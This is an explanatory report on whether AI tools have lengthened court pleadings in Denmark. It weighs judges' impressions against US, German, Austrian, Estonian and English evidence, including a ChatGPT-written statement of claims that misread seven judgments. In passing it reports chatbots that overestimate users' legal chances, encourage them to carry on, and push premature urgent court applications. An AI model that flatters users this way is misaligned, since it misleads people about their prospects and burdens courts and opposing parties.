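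Judges can also refuse to grant the extra time. If they hold half of the overrunning hearings to a single day, *s* falls from 20% to 10%, and the added wait falls from 1.2 months a year to 0.6. Advokatsamfundet argues that courts can save a lot of hearing time if the judge studies the case thoroughly before setting the date and length of the hearing. But the judge must then read the case earlier, and may have to reread it before the hearing. A judge who shortens a hearing without reading the pleadings risks leaving too little time for the argument that decides the case.

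The example also treats hearing days as the scarce resource, but the scarce resource may be judges' time. A judge spends more than a day on a one-day hearing, because they also have to prepare for it and write the judgment. Suppose each case takes two and a half days of a judge's time in total, and the court has exactly enough judge time for its 100 cases. An extra half day in court for 20% of cases then lengthens the wait by about half a month each year, less than half the earlier result. If those cases also take half a day longer to read and write up, the figure rises to about one month. The effect of long pleadings therefore depends on how much they add to desk work as well as to hearings, and Herzog's example only quantifies the hearings.

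New judges could eventually stop the queue from growing, but slowly, and criminal cases are unlikely to make room because they have priority. The other way it stops growing is that people give up on going to court. Advokatsamfundet says the long waits already deter people from bringing new larger civil cases. Each person who stays away shortens the queue for the others, so the official average could stabilise because fewer people were getting a judgment.

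### A longer hearing is not a case half as long again

A case that takes 23.1 months lasts about 700 days, and the hearing normally takes one or a few of them. Adding half a day to a one-day hearing directly lengthens the case by less than 0.1%. If the whole case took 50% longer, it would last almost 35 months.

The larger effect is on later cases, which wait longer in the queue, but this delay builds up slowly unless *s* is high. In the invented court, at *s* = 20%, the wait would take almost ten years to grow from 23.1 months to 35. If every hearing took half a day longer, it would take about two years. Herzog was also looking two years ahead when he said he could be worried.

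Nobody knows the value of *s* in Denmark. The court statistics record how many months a case takes and how it ends, but not how many hours the court set aside for the hearing or how many it used.

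## Is AI the reason the pleadings have grown?

AI is probably one of the reasons. It has made long documents much easier to write, and Danish lawyers started using it in the two years or so before the judges complained. But neither judge has traced any of the very long pleadings to a chatbot, and lawyers were writing too much well before they had chatbots.

### When did Danish lawyers start using AI?

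OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but Danish lawyers were slow to use such tools on legal questions. In the master's thesis *Advokaters anvendelse af kunstig intelligens*, Jensen (2024) noted that they used AI only to a very limited extent for specific problems of Danish law. Jensen also tested AI models on such problems. The best, Claude 3 Opus, averaged 75% accuracy when given the most precise instructions. At that accuracy, lawyers had to check every answer, which reduced the time the tool saved.

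By early 2025, chatbot answers had openly appeared in at least one Danish court case. A party in a civil case before the Maritime and Commercial High Court (*Sø- og Handelsretten*) wanted the court's experts to respond to ChatGPT's answers to the party's own questions. The other side objected, and the court refused in a brief order. *Anvendelse af generativ AI i syn- og skøn* (2025), an article about the order, argues that courts should allow such evidence in future, within limits. The dispute was about using AI answers as evidence, so we can learn little from it about how lawyers were writing their pleadings.

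Using AI at work has since become normal in the professions around the courts. Djøf (2026), the union that publishes Djøfbladet, reported in June that 87% of its members use AI in their work. Even among members with AI training, only 41% felt they had the skills they needed. Many Djøf members are economists or civil servants, so the survey does not show how many litigators use AI or how many use it for pleadings. Realtid's *Storbyrån lägger 10 miljarder på AI* reports that 89% of partners at law firms in Sweden say their firm uses AI.

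The order of events therefore fits Herzog's suspicion. Lawyers made little use of AI in 2024, it was common around them by the middle of 2026, and the judges complained that November. But the Supreme Court had already said in its 2025 guidance that written material took up far more space than it used to. If Jensen was right about 2024, some of that growth must have had another cause.

### What do law firms spend on AI?

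Herzog's main argument was that law firms are investing heavily in AI tools, and at least one large Danish firm describes its plans that way. According to Accura's *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), the firm tested leading AI products in pilot projects across its business areas in 2025. A full roll-out was under way when the general meeting approved the report in May 2026. Accura intends to "investere massivt" (invest massively) in AI in the coming years, but the report does not give an amount in kroner.

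It is hard to tell how much another large firm, Bech-Bruun, spends on AI, because its *Årsrapport 2025* (2026) has no separate item for it. Software subscriptions would normally belong under "other external costs", which rose from 209.0 million kroner in 2024 to 214.5 million in 2025. If the whole increase of 5.4 million had gone on AI, it would have been about 12,000 kroner for each of the firm's 444 full-time employees. The real figure could be close to zero, or it could be higher if savings elsewhere offset part of the spending.

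Much of the spending may never appear as a purchase. The British-American firm A&O Shearman plans to invest 1.1 billion dollars in AI over five years, but Realtid reports that most of this is lawyers' time. Each practice group must set aside at least 3% of its billable hours to develop AI tools. In a Danish firm's accounts, hours like these would be counted as salaries.

Even a reliable total would be weak evidence about the 120-page statement of claims. Accura mainly advises companies and public bodies on acquisitions, property and renewable energy. A person with a broken gearbox is more likely to hire a small local firm, which could produce 120 pages with an ordinary chatbot subscription and no large investment.

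### Seven real judgments, all misread

The most detailed Danish account of AI in a pleading concerns the defence lawyer Erbil Kaya. In autumn 2025 he represented a Latvian woman in the Supreme Court. A district court and a high court had both convicted her of stabbing someone and ordered her expulsion from Denmark. Before the hearing, Kaya sent the court and the prosecution a statement of claims that summarised seven earlier judgments in support of her case.

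Djøfbladet later obtained the document through an access request and checked the summaries. The magazine found that all seven judgments had been wholly or partly misread, B.T. reported in September 2026. One summary described a defendant without children as a parent. Another described a case as one of violence when it was about handling stolen goods and breaking the weapons law. Family ties can weigh heavily when a court decides whether to expel someone, so an invented child may affect the decision.

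Kaya replied that a trusted employee had used ChatGPT to write the summaries. He accepted responsibility for the document and admitted that he had not read it through before it went to the Supreme Court. He stressed that the judgments were real and relevant, and said that only some of the summaries should have been different on certain points. Djøfbladet, however, found errors in every summary.

The Supreme Court upheld the expulsion. It would not comment on the case, but wrote that its judges always make their own assessment and do not depend on a document such as a statement of claims. Nicolaj Sivan Holst, a law professor at Aarhus University, saw no "reel risiko" (real risk) that the errors had led the court to a wrong decision, because the court knows the case law itself.

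This is convincing for the Supreme Court, whose judges have the time and experience to notice a misdescribed precedent. A single judge with a full calendar might not always notice. In Leipzig, according to Kurier, a defendant in a fraud case used a chatbot to write a motion accusing a judge of bias, and he won even though the motion was full of errors. If the Supreme Court's judges would consult the judgments anyway, as its answer suggests, a list of references would have served them as well as the seven summaries.

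In Kaya's case, a lawyer's pleading containing ChatGPT text reached Denmark's highest court. The case does not help explain why pleadings have grown, because the reported fault was error rather than length, and seven case summaries can fit on a couple of pages. The same is true of the Danish lawyer fined for citing judgments that did not exist, and of the casino reply that Waage described.

An Austrian case links AI use to excessive length more clearly. Gernot Kanduth, president of the Austrian judges' association, told Kurier about a man who had used a chatbot to apply for legal aid. Such an application needs only one or two pages, but his ran to 60 and contained 30 citations of Supreme Court decisions, all invented. The invented citations leave little doubt that he used a chatbot, and the usual length of an application gives a fair idea of how much the chatbot added. But he was trying to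 get a lawyer, so his application cannot show how lawyers use the same tools.

### Cheap to write, slow to read

The economic argument that AI has lengthened pleadings is stronger than the documentary evidence found so far. Suppose a lawyer working without AI writes two pages an hour and charges 2,000 kroner an hour. A 120-page statement of claims then takes 60 hours and costs the client 120,000 kroner, almost half the price of the 250,000-kroner car. Few clients would pay that, so few lawyers would write such a long statement without AI.

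Using a chatbot changes only the writer's time in this calculation. The judge still needs nearly three hours for a full reading, and so does the other side's lawyer. The figures below assume that giving the chatbot its instructions and material takes one hour.

| How the 120 pages come about | Hours for the lawyer who files them | Hours for the judge and the opposing lawyer together |
|---|---|---|
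| The lawyer writes them | 60 | 6 |
| A chatbot writes them and the lawyer reads them | 4 | 6 |
| A chatbot writes them and nobody reads them before filing | 1 | 6 |

When the lawyer wrote every page, filing a long document took ten times as much work as reading it. In the last row, filing takes a sixth as much work as reading. The opposing client pays for three hours of reading, which comes to 6,000 kroner at the same rate, and the public pays for the judge's three hours.

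The table also shows that an extra page adds "almost nothing" to the work only for someone who doesn't read it. Checking the 120 pages of a chatbot's draft takes a lawyer three hours, and longer if the case summaries have to be compared with the judgments. Anyone who does that has a good reason to cut the draft and will notice much of what is superfluous. The longest documents therefore probably come from people who read their own drafts least carefully. Kaya's admission that he had not read his statement of claims is relevant here, though nobody reported that it was long.

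Judges and prosecutors elsewhere have described the same imbalance. Kanduth said that AI writes 400 pages very quickly but a person needs many times as long to read them, according to Realtid's *Österrikes domare lägger ner arbetet* (2026). He was referring to lawyers, but mainly to parties without one. At the judge's reading speed in the table, 400 pages would take more than nine hours to read.

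Jan Reckendorff, then Denmark's chief prosecutor, gave a similar warning months before the two judges. He told Advokaten (2026), the magazine of the Danish Bar and Law Society, that AI must not become yet another thief of time. He said it would be no good if lawyers used it to produce "kilometervis af processkrifter" (kilometres of pleadings) and speeches that they then read aloud for hours in court. He did not claim to have seen this in Danish courts. The court documents that worried him most were English ones with invented judgments.

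### Why the extra arguments stay in

AI makes long pleadings cheaper to write, but lawyers also need a motive to write them. One motive is fear of omitting an argument that might have won, and AI makes this fear worse. A lawyer who thought of five arguments never had to justify leaving out others that nobody had mentioned. If a chatbot lists twenty, the lawyer has to reject fifteen to keep the pleading to five, knowing that the client could ask a chatbot the same question after losing the case.

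Some clients consult a chatbot before the case starts. Realtid's *AI används för att ge råd i skilsmässor* describes a survey of 133 lawyers at Cordell & Cordell, an American family-law firm, in which 80% said clients had sent them letters, draft court documents or legal strategies that the lawyers suspected came from AI. These were only suspicions, and divorcing Americans may behave differently from Danish car buyers. Still, a lawyer who receives ten pages of chatbot arguments from a client can either spend time explaining why eight of them are useless, which may annoy the client, or paste them into the pleading in a minute.

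The client's draft is also likely to be one-sided. Chatbots tend to work from the user's account without asking for the other party's evidence. In Realtid's *Nya trenden*, lawyers say that AI often overestimates users' chances and encourages them to carry on. A buyer who has read an encouraging answer may think his lawyer's four-page statement of claims shows a lack of effort.

Fees can encourage either longer or shorter pleadings. A lawyer who charges by the hour can't bill for the 56 hours that a chatbot saves in the table, but can bill for the hours spent checking and shortening the draft. A lawyer on a fixed fee earns the same whether or not the draft is shortened, and saves time by leaving it long. Fixed fees may therefore encourage longer pleadings once AI does the writing. Before chatbots they discouraged length, because each extra page took the lawyer unpaid time to write.

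Large firms are moving slowly towards fixed fees. Realtid reports that A&O Shearman's income from fixed fees has grown by 15% in two years, partly because of AI, although the firm still bills most of its work by the hour. Big banks are demanding discounts from their law firms because of AI. If Danish clients do the same, their lawyers will have less paid time to remove what the chatbot added. Clients could also refuse to pay for unnecessary pages, but private individuals rarely know which pages are unnecessary.

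### Pleadings were long before chatbots

Around 2010, the Vienna lawyer Irene Welser complained in the Austrian newspaper Wiener Zeitung about excessive pleadings with far too detailed legal arguments and citations, often irrelevant to the case. Her description would also fit Waage's 120 pages. At the time, Austrian judges were also threatening to strike over staff shortages.

Welser thought that some lawyers wrote this way deliberately. She described pleadings as "Nebelbomben" (smoke bombs) that hid the facts that mattered. A defendant who expects to lose may want the case to last. That motive exists with or without AI, although AI makes such pleadings easier to write. It also makes sense in the car case, where the dealer keeps the 250,000 kroner for as long as the dispute goes on.

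Other lawyers probably write too much out of habit. Reckendorff advised lawyers to stick to the main points and stop springing surprises. He said the importance of a focused argument became especially clear to him when he was a high court judge in 2003 and 2004. Retsplejerådet's 2023 warning about needlessly long pleadings also fits this explanation.

But habit alone cannot explain why pleadings have grown, because an unchanged habit would produce pleadings of the same length. Something must have strengthened the habit, and AI is only one possible cause.

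Technology has made legal writing easier several times. Jensen mentions the electronic typewriters of the 1970s, which made longer texts more practical, and Karnov Online, which in 2001 let Danish lawyers search collections of legislation in one place. With a word processor and a database, a lawyer could paste long extracts from judgments into a pleading twenty years before ChatGPT. A firm with many similar cases could reuse the same ten pages in each. Such copying could easily produce the long case summaries that Waage complains about.

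The courts' move to digital filing in the late 2010s better explains large bundles of attachments than long legal arguments. It did remove another small obstacle to length, since a lawyer who once had to print and send several copies of a 120-page document now uploads one file. But writing 120 pages was always more work than printing and sending them, and the judges' complaint came several years after the move.

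More of Danish law now also comes from Europe. Denmark incorporated the European Convention on Human Rights into its own law in 1992, and every year the human rights court in Strasbourg and the EU court in Luxembourg issue more judgments that a lawyer might cite. More specifically for the car case, new EU rules on consumer sales began to apply in January 2022, eleven months before ChatGPT appeared. Lawyers who then cited the EU court more often in disputes about defective goods may simply have been responding to the new law. This could account for a few extra pages, but not for those on human rights.

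AI explains a recent and sudden increase in small cases better than any of these other causes, but they explain a slow increase over twenty years at least as well as AI does. The judges' remarks do not establish which pattern occurred. The causes may also have worked together, since a chatbot can quickly find EU judgments, reuse an old pleading and develop the side issues a lawyer wants to raise.

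### Can a reader tell who wrote it?

Length, irrelevant law and piles of citations cannot by themselves identify a chatbot, however sure an experienced judge may feel, because human lawyers have produced them for years. Former Bavarian justice minister Winfried Bausback said AI-generated pleadings were reportedly sometimes too long and not focused enough on the case, according to Abendzeitung's *Richter KI*. Welser gave almost the same description of lawyers' work around 2010.

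AI-written pleadings resemble lawyers' own because language models learn from text that includes judgments and legal commentary, and so imitate lawyers' phrasing. Lawyers also edit what the models write, and may ask a chatbot to polish their own text. A pleading that combines a human argument, AI-written summaries and a few pages copied from a 2019 case has no single author to detect. Invented judgments and chatbot replies left in by mistake are better clues than phrasing, but they identify only careless users.

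Even proof that a lawyer used AI would not show that AI made the document long. Suppose lawyers write 100 pleadings, half of them with AI, and that 10% of those written without AI are far too long, compared with 20% of those written with it. That makes five overlong pleadings written without AI and ten written with it. A judge who knew how each was written would find that lawyers had used AI for two thirds of the overlong ones. But ten would have been overlong if no one had used AI, so AI added only five.

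These percentages are invented, and AI's real effect may be much larger. The example shows why a judge cannot measure that effect by collecting long pleadings that sound like ChatGPT. Short pleadings matter just as much, including those that a lawyer shortened with AI, which judges have no reason to complain about.

### Counting the pages

The courts' web portal should hold most of the material needed to settle the question. A program could count the pages and words of every writ, defence, later pleading and statement of claims filed since the courts moved civil cases online. Word counts are the better measure because a lawyer can cut the number of pages by using a smaller font. Attachments would need a separate count, since the length of a repair report, for example, doesn't show how much the lawyer wrote.

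It would be better to track the length of pleadings quarter by quarter than to compare those from before and after the start of 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. The rival explanations predict growth at different times and in different cases. And if Danish lawyers still used AI very little in 2024, the simpler comparison would combine two years of little AI use with two years of heavier use, making AI's effect look smaller.

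| Explanation | When documents should grow | Where they should grow most |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Mainly from 2024 or 2025 | Small cases, where long documents used to cost too much, and cases without lawyers |
| Digital filing | Soon after the move to the portal | Attachments and bundles |
| EU and human-rights law | Gradually, with a step when new rules take effect | Areas with much European law, such as consumer sales |
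| Copied text | Gradually | Firms with many similar cases, with the same passages recurring |
| Habit | No clear growth | The same lawyers year after year |

Researchers would have to separate the cases by type and value, because an increase in building disputes could otherwise be mistaken for lawyers writing more. They would also have to separate parties with and without lawyers. If people without lawyers file longer documents and become more numerous, the average rises even if lawyers write no more than before. For small claims, the comparison should use the writ and the defence, because the court normally writes the final summary in the simplified procedure.

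An average could also mislead because a few very long documents can raise it sharply. If five out of 100 five-page statements of claim grew to 120 pages, the average would more than double, to 10.75 pages, while the typical document would still have five. Those five documents would contain more than half of all the pages. The judges could therefore be right about their reading load even if most lawyers wrote as before, so a useful study would report both the median length and the lengths of the longest few per cent.

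A more direct test would compare law firms that adopted AI at different times. Suppose the typical statement of claim grew from eight pages to twelve at firms that introduced AI in 2025, and from eight to nine at firms that waited. Judging by the firms that waited, the early firms' statements would probably have grown by one page without AI, so AI may explain the other three. The comparison would be unfair if the early firms had also taken on more complicated cases. It could help to ask the lawyers behind a random sample of pleadings, in an anonymous survey, how they wrote them.

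Neither judge cited such a count in the published remarks. Philenews' *Πώς η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αλλάζει τη Δικαιοσύνη* reports that Anand Shah and Joshua Levy used court records for related research in the United States, counting people suing without a lawyer. A Danish study could start with far fewer documents. The 1,339 ordinary civil cases that ended in a judgment after oral argument in the first half of 2025 would normally have produced at least two statements of claims each, or about 2,700 files.

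## What has been measured in other countries?

The largest foreign studies of AI's effect on courts count cases and the steps taken in them rather than pages. They come from the United States, where people without lawyers have begun to sue much more often. German courts that deal with welfare benefits also report a steep rise in cases. There is less evidence about the length of documents, and most of it is what judges and prosecutors say they have noticed.

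### Four and a half million American cases

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases filed in the American federal courts since the 2005 fiscal year. They left out prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation, such as thousands of suits over one product. They matched the cases to 46 million entries from dockets, the courts' running lists of what happens in each case, such as when someone files a motion or a response, or when the court issues an order or sets a hearing. The entries come from 54 of the 94 federal district courts. Those 54 courts handle about 80% of the cases.

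Suing in US federal court without a lawyer is demanding. Filing costs $405, and a dispute that doesn't involve federal law normally qualifies only if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. A dispute over a 250,000-kroner car would usually go to a state court. State and local courts handle over 90% of American civil litigation. Shah and Levy expect the effect to be larger there, but their study doesn't measure it.

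From 2005 to 2022, cases with at least one self-represented litigant made up about 11% of the federal total. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in the year ending September 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Cases in which both sides had lawyers did not become rarer, so most of the new self-represented litigants probably wouldn't have gone to court otherwise, although some may have dropped their lawyers while other people hired lawyers.

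Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. The number of cases with only a self-represented plaintiff almost doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while the number with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. If Americans had simply become less able to pay for lawyers, more defendants should have been without one too.

Shah and Levy also divided 86 types of case into 48 "simple" ones, in which people had often gone without a lawyer before AI, and 38 "complex" ones, in which they rarely had. The simple types include civil rights claims and foreclosures, and the complex types include patents and product liability. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple types and barely moved in the complex ones. This would make sense if chatbots help mainly with writing the first document, since a patent suit also needs expert witnesses and months of work on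 the evidence.

### What the 158% measures

The study's best-known figure is a 158% rise in docket entries from self-represented cases. This is the rise in the total for an average court, not in the number of entries per case. It includes only entries made in the first 180 days of each case and compares the average before AI with the second quarter of 2025.

Suppose a court used to receive 100 such cases a quarter, with the earlier average of 16.9 entries, or 1,690 entries in total. By the spring of 2025 it would have been receiving about 187 cases a quarter with an average of 23.3 entries, or roughly 4,360 in total. The average case has 38% more entries, and the rest of the growth comes from the higher number of cases.

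| Docket entries per case in the first 180 days | Before AI | Second quarter of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-represented, all types | 16.9 | 23.3 | +38% |
| Self-represented, simple types | 16.4 | 24.3 | +48% |
| Self-represented, complex types | 19.0 | 19.2 | +1% |
| Lawyers on both sides | 18.2 | 22.5 | +23% |

The last row is the foreign count closest to the Danish complaint, because it concerns lawyers. Lawyers bring most of the cases, so even four extra entries per case add up. In a court with 1,000 cases, 110 of them self-represented, lawyers' cases would produce about 3,800 extra entries and self-represented cases about 2,900. This assumes that self-represented cases grow as in the example above and that the number of lawyers' cases stays the same. Shah and Levy's abstract is about people without lawyers, but by this estimate more than half of the additional activity came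 from cases in which everyone had a lawyer.

This calculation is rough. If self-represented cases made up 14% of cases at the start, as they do in one of the study's two databases, the two groups contribute about equally. The data on lawyers' cases have a gap in late 2024. A docket entry can be a one-line order or a 200-page brief, so the count cannot show whether lawyers wrote longer documents or only filed more of them.

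The extra activity had not made cases slower. The share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days was about the same after 2022 as before the pandemic, and the results for 90 days and a full year were similar. But docket entries only rose sharply in 2025, and a court can absorb extra work for a while before its cases slow down. In Denmark, a civil case that goes to a main hearing takes almost two years on average, so a delay could build up long after the first 180 days.

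### AI text in the complaints

These counts don't show who used AI. To find out, Shah and Levy sampled 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. A complaint is the document that opens an American civil case, like the Danish writ. They picked a random day, then a random civil case from that day, and downloaded the first document if it was available and readable. They removed the court system's header and ran the rest through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a text came from AI. They counted a complaint as a hit if Pangram estimated a probability above zero that AI had generated its contents.

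Pangram flagged one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. In later samples of 200 complaints each, it flagged two from 2023, seven from 2024, 21 from 2025 and 36 from early 2026. The last figure is the study's 18%, but with a sample of 200, the true share could reasonably be anywhere from 13% to 24%.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticizes this part of the study because the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram did not test legal text, and because AI detectors have wrongly flagged people who write in a second language. The results for the early complaints largely answer the first objection, since those complaints are also legal text and Pangram flagged only one of the 800. Missed AI text is the greater concern, because the response cites an experiment in which paraphrasing reduced a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. The 18% is therefore more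 likely to underestimate than overestimate the share of complaints that contain some AI text.

But "some" may mean a single polished paragraph. Georgetown Law also mistakenly describes the 1,600 documents as filings by people without lawyers. The sample includes lawyers' complaints, and probably overrepresents them, because lawyers, journalists and researchers supply much of the public archive it came from. Shah and Levy give one rate for everyone, so the 18% doesn't measure AI use by lawyers or laypeople separately.

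A second American study, Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026), used 2.8 million federal filings and found that plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% of the total before ChatGPT to 16.94% after it. The match with Shah and Levy's figures is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both studies rely on the same federal database. Cohen-Sasson's study adds an analysis of 12,842 complaints that people wrote without a lawyer, in civil rights cases and a mixed group of other cases under federal statutes.

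Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots favour and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson counted only the increase over that earlier level. The increase was 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people had composed freely and 4.3 points among those written on the courts' standard forms.

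The flagged free-form complaints had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 in the unflagged free-form complaints. In a ten-page document of 3,500 words, that would be about 21 citations instead of 15. This resembles Waage's description of pleadings full of summarised judgments, although citation density doesn't measure how long the pleadings are.

Despite the citations, people who filed the flagged complaints won no more often than the others, and courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints whose cases had ended, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Weak cases may explain this better than AI does, since people who can't find a lawyer to represent them have more reason to ask a chatbot. Shah and Levy looked at all self-represented cases together and found only a small rise in dismissals, from about 60% to 63% of those that ended early. The two results are compatible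 because, if one complaint in six is AI-written, a gap of 7.5 percentage points adds little more than one point to the overall rate.

### What else changed in America?

A before-and-after comparison can rule out causes of a sudden rise that stayed the same throughout, such as the federal filing fee and the difficulty of pleading a case. But everyone in the country gained access to ChatGPT at once, so there is no group of Americans without it for comparison. Anything else that changed nationally at the same time could have contributed to the rise.

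Shah and Levy acknowledge this and write that they do not claim to have identified a causal effect, but in their conclusion they go further and call the increase "technology-driven". They do have good evidence against local causes, because all but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

Georgetown Law proposes two national causes, the first of which is the economy. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers. But people sued over debts are defendants, and the number of cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell. Debt could still have produced some plaintiffs, such as homeowners who sue to stop a foreclosure. It might also explain why the simple types of case grew most, since people with little money are more likely to be in a civil rights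 or foreclosure case than in a patent suit.

The response also says the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT. Shah and Levy's own appendix partly supports this. In one of their databases, the self-represented share grew from 12.5% in fiscal year 2021 to 14.1% in 2022, which ended two months before OpenAI released the chatbot. However, the share had also been 14.1% in 2019, so this looks like a recovery from the pandemic. By 2025 it had reached 19.9%, far above the 2019 level. Cohen-Sasson, after adjusting for the pandemic, similarly found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers was almost flat before ChatGPT and then grew by about three percentage points a year.

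The second proposed cause, politics, is harder to dismiss. By October 2025, the federal consumer protection agency had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department had frozen new civil rights litigation. People who might have relied on the government would then have had to sue for themselves. This could explain part of the jump in 2025, including some of the growth in docket entries, but it cannot explain why the share of self-represented cases had already risen clearly above its old level in 2024.

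Vermont is an example of how AI and long waits for immigration decisions can together increase the number of self-represented cases. Its federal court used to receive about 45 such cases a year, but it received 1,121 in fiscal year 2024. Almost all the new ones came from immigrants who wanted a judge to order a decision on their delayed applications. In online forums, applicants recommended Vermont's small, fast court and explained how to file there. One popular guide included instructions to have Microsoft's Copilot write the petition and pay a lawyer $150 to check it. Without Vermont, the national share that year would have been 16.6% instead of 17.1%.

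### Germany's social courts

German social courts hear disputes about unemployment benefit, health insurance and other social security. Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, explained in taz's *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* why AI affects these courts so much. With few exceptions, claimants pay no court fee, need no lawyer and don't have to pay the authority's costs if they lose. Lawyers earn so little from these cases that one claimant asked 25 and found nobody to take the case.

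| Courts | Periods compared | All cases or ordinary suits | Urgent applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 68 social courts | 2025 with 2024 | Suits up 10%, to more than 263,500 | Up 47%, to almost 40,000 |
| Berlin-Brandenburg | 2026 with 2025 | All cases up 28% | No separate figure |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | First quarter of 2026 with first quarter of 2025 | No separate figure | From about 1,400 to 3,600 |
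| Lower Saxony | First half of 2026 with first half of 2025 | Suits up 21%, to 14,120 | Up 106%, to 3,083 |
| Bavaria | Third quarter of 2026 with third quarter of 2025 | All cases up 27% | More than doubled |

The national figures come from WNOZ's *KI erleichtert Rechtsweg und erhöht Zahl der Sozialklagen*. The figures for Berlin-Brandenburg and North Rhine-Westphalia come from Último Segundo's *Processos gerados por IA inundam tribunais na Alemanha* (2026), a Brazilian version of a Deutsche Welle report. Haufe's *Künstliche Intelligenz treibt Klagezahlen an Sozialgerichten in die Höhe* (2026) covers Lower Saxony, and Sonntagsblatt's *Landessozialgerichts-Präsidentin kritisiert Klageflut aufgrund von KI* covers Bavaria.

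These are counts of cases, and the courts did not record which claimants had used AI. The judge who gave the 28% figure for Berlin-Brandenburg said AI was certainly part of the reason. He added that the federal government had introduced stricter sanctions for unemployed people this year, and a person who loses benefits has something new to challenge.

The stricter sanctions may well have added to this year's rise in benefit cases, but something else had started it, because the sanctions cannot explain the rise in 2025. New cases rose by 15.6% that year at the Berlin social court and by about 9% at Brandenburg's four courts, according to Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg (2026), the region's higher social court. In North Rhine-Westphalia, urgent cases were already up 55%, according to Neue Richter*innenvereinigung's *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a judges'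 association's press release. Health insurance cases in Bavaria also grew by 37% in the third quarter of 2026, and sanctions on the unemployed have little to do with health insurance.

AI may not have been the only cause of that. In May, the president of Bavaria's higher social court suspected a combination of AI, an ageing population, economic insecurity and forthcoming changes in the law, according to Sonntagsblatt's *Bayerns Sozialgerichte melden starken Anstieg bei Klagen und Eilanträgen*. But ageing is too slow to double the number of urgent applications within a year, and it would not make people prefer an urgent application to an ordinary suit. Chatbots can do so, and Neue Richter*innenvereinigung describes them advising people to make an urgent application to the court before they have even applied for the benefit.

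Judges must deal with urgent cases first, so ordinary ones wait longer. The Bavarian president called this a vicious circle, because longer waits lead more claimants to file urgent applications. This reverses several years of progress. UA.News' *Germany’s social courts see surge in filings, some linked to AI* (2026) reports that the backlog had shrunk by more than a quarter in seven years, to 325,000 pending cases at the end of 2024.

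The Danish judges warn of a different kind of delay. A lawyer who files 120 pages about a car takes up more of the judge's time when his turn comes, but he does not move ahead of anyone.

German judges also complain about length. The president of the social court in Potsdam received an 800-page filing, and Bindra reports in *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe* that people sometimes use more than 100 pages for what needs only a few. Neither figure shows how long filings usually are. Julia Pfeffer, a social court judge in Hesse, told the news agency dpa that AI-written pleadings were increasing mainly in proceedings that don't require a lawyer, WNOZ reports. If the same is true in Denmark, AI is changing laypeople's filings more than those of the lawyers whom Waage and Herzog criticised.

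### Long filings in Austria and Estonia

The Austrian examples, the 400-page filing and the 60-page application for legal aid, also mostly concern people without lawyers. The head of a judges' association chose these examples, and he had good reason to choose striking ones.

The closest parallel to the Danish warning is from Estonia. Astrid Asi, the country's prosecutor general, said that AI was making procedural documents much longer and that it was not uncommon for courts to receive applications of 50 or 60 pages, according to ERR News' *Courts, local government being inundated with sometimes comedic AI-generated submissions*. Her "not uncommon" is more informative than Waage's "up to 120 pages" because it describes how often long documents arrive, not only the worst case. But like Waage, she gave no count, and she did not say how many of the applications came from lawyers.

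The appeal court in Tartu, Estonia, concluded that a state-appointed defence lawyer had used AI for an appeal that cited rulings that did not exist or meant something else. It cut his fee by as much as two thirds. As with Kaya in Denmark, the reported problem was false law rather than the length of the filing.

### Why do English judges like AI-assisted filings?

In June 2026, members of the House of Lords asked Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice and head of the judiciary in England and Wales, whether people who could no longer get legal aid were slowing the courts down. She agreed that they were, but said AI could help. Many judges had told her that AI-assisted submissions from such people were "more helpful and easier to digest" than those written without it, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Annual evidence session with the Lady Chief Justice* (2026). She added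 that the AI-assisted submissions were shorter.

Her remark contradicts the idea that AI always makes documents longer. It is no better measured than the Danish claim, because she was repeating what colleagues had told her. But she leads around 24,000 judges and presumably hears from more of them than Herzog does, and her remark does not help judges argue for more staff.

The two impressions can both be correct because the judges are comparing AI text with different things. A person without legal training may send the court twenty handwritten pages that don't state the claim until page 14, and a chatbot can turn them into five orderly ones. A lawyer can already write an orderly pleading, and a chatbot makes it easier for him to add 50 pages to it. James Boasberg, who heads the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., told Law360 that AI makes laypeople's filings more coherent, but also longer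 and at times more convoluted. The only invented citations he had seen came from lawyers.

In England, a person asking a tribunal to reconsider its decision sent four documents totalling 47 pages, the Law Gazette reports. The judge thought AI had composed them and found them long, highly repetitive and hard to understand in places. She said it would be easier for the tribunal if people wrote a single document in their own words.

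### Which findings carry over to Denmark?

| Evidence | Who writes | What has changed | Count or impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two Danish judges | Mainly lawyers | Longer pleadings | Impression |
| Shah and Levy | Both, with the focus on laypeople | More cases and more docket entries per case | Count |
| Cohen-Sasson | Laypeople | More cases, and denser citations in AI-flagged complaints | Count, with AI use inferred from style |
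| German social courts | Mainly laypeople | More cases, above all urgent ones | Count of cases, impression of length |
| Austrian judges' association | Mainly laypeople | Longer documents | Individual examples |
| Estonia's prosecutor general | Not specified | Longer documents | Impression |
| England's Lady Chief Justice | Laypeople | Shorter and clearer documents | Impression |

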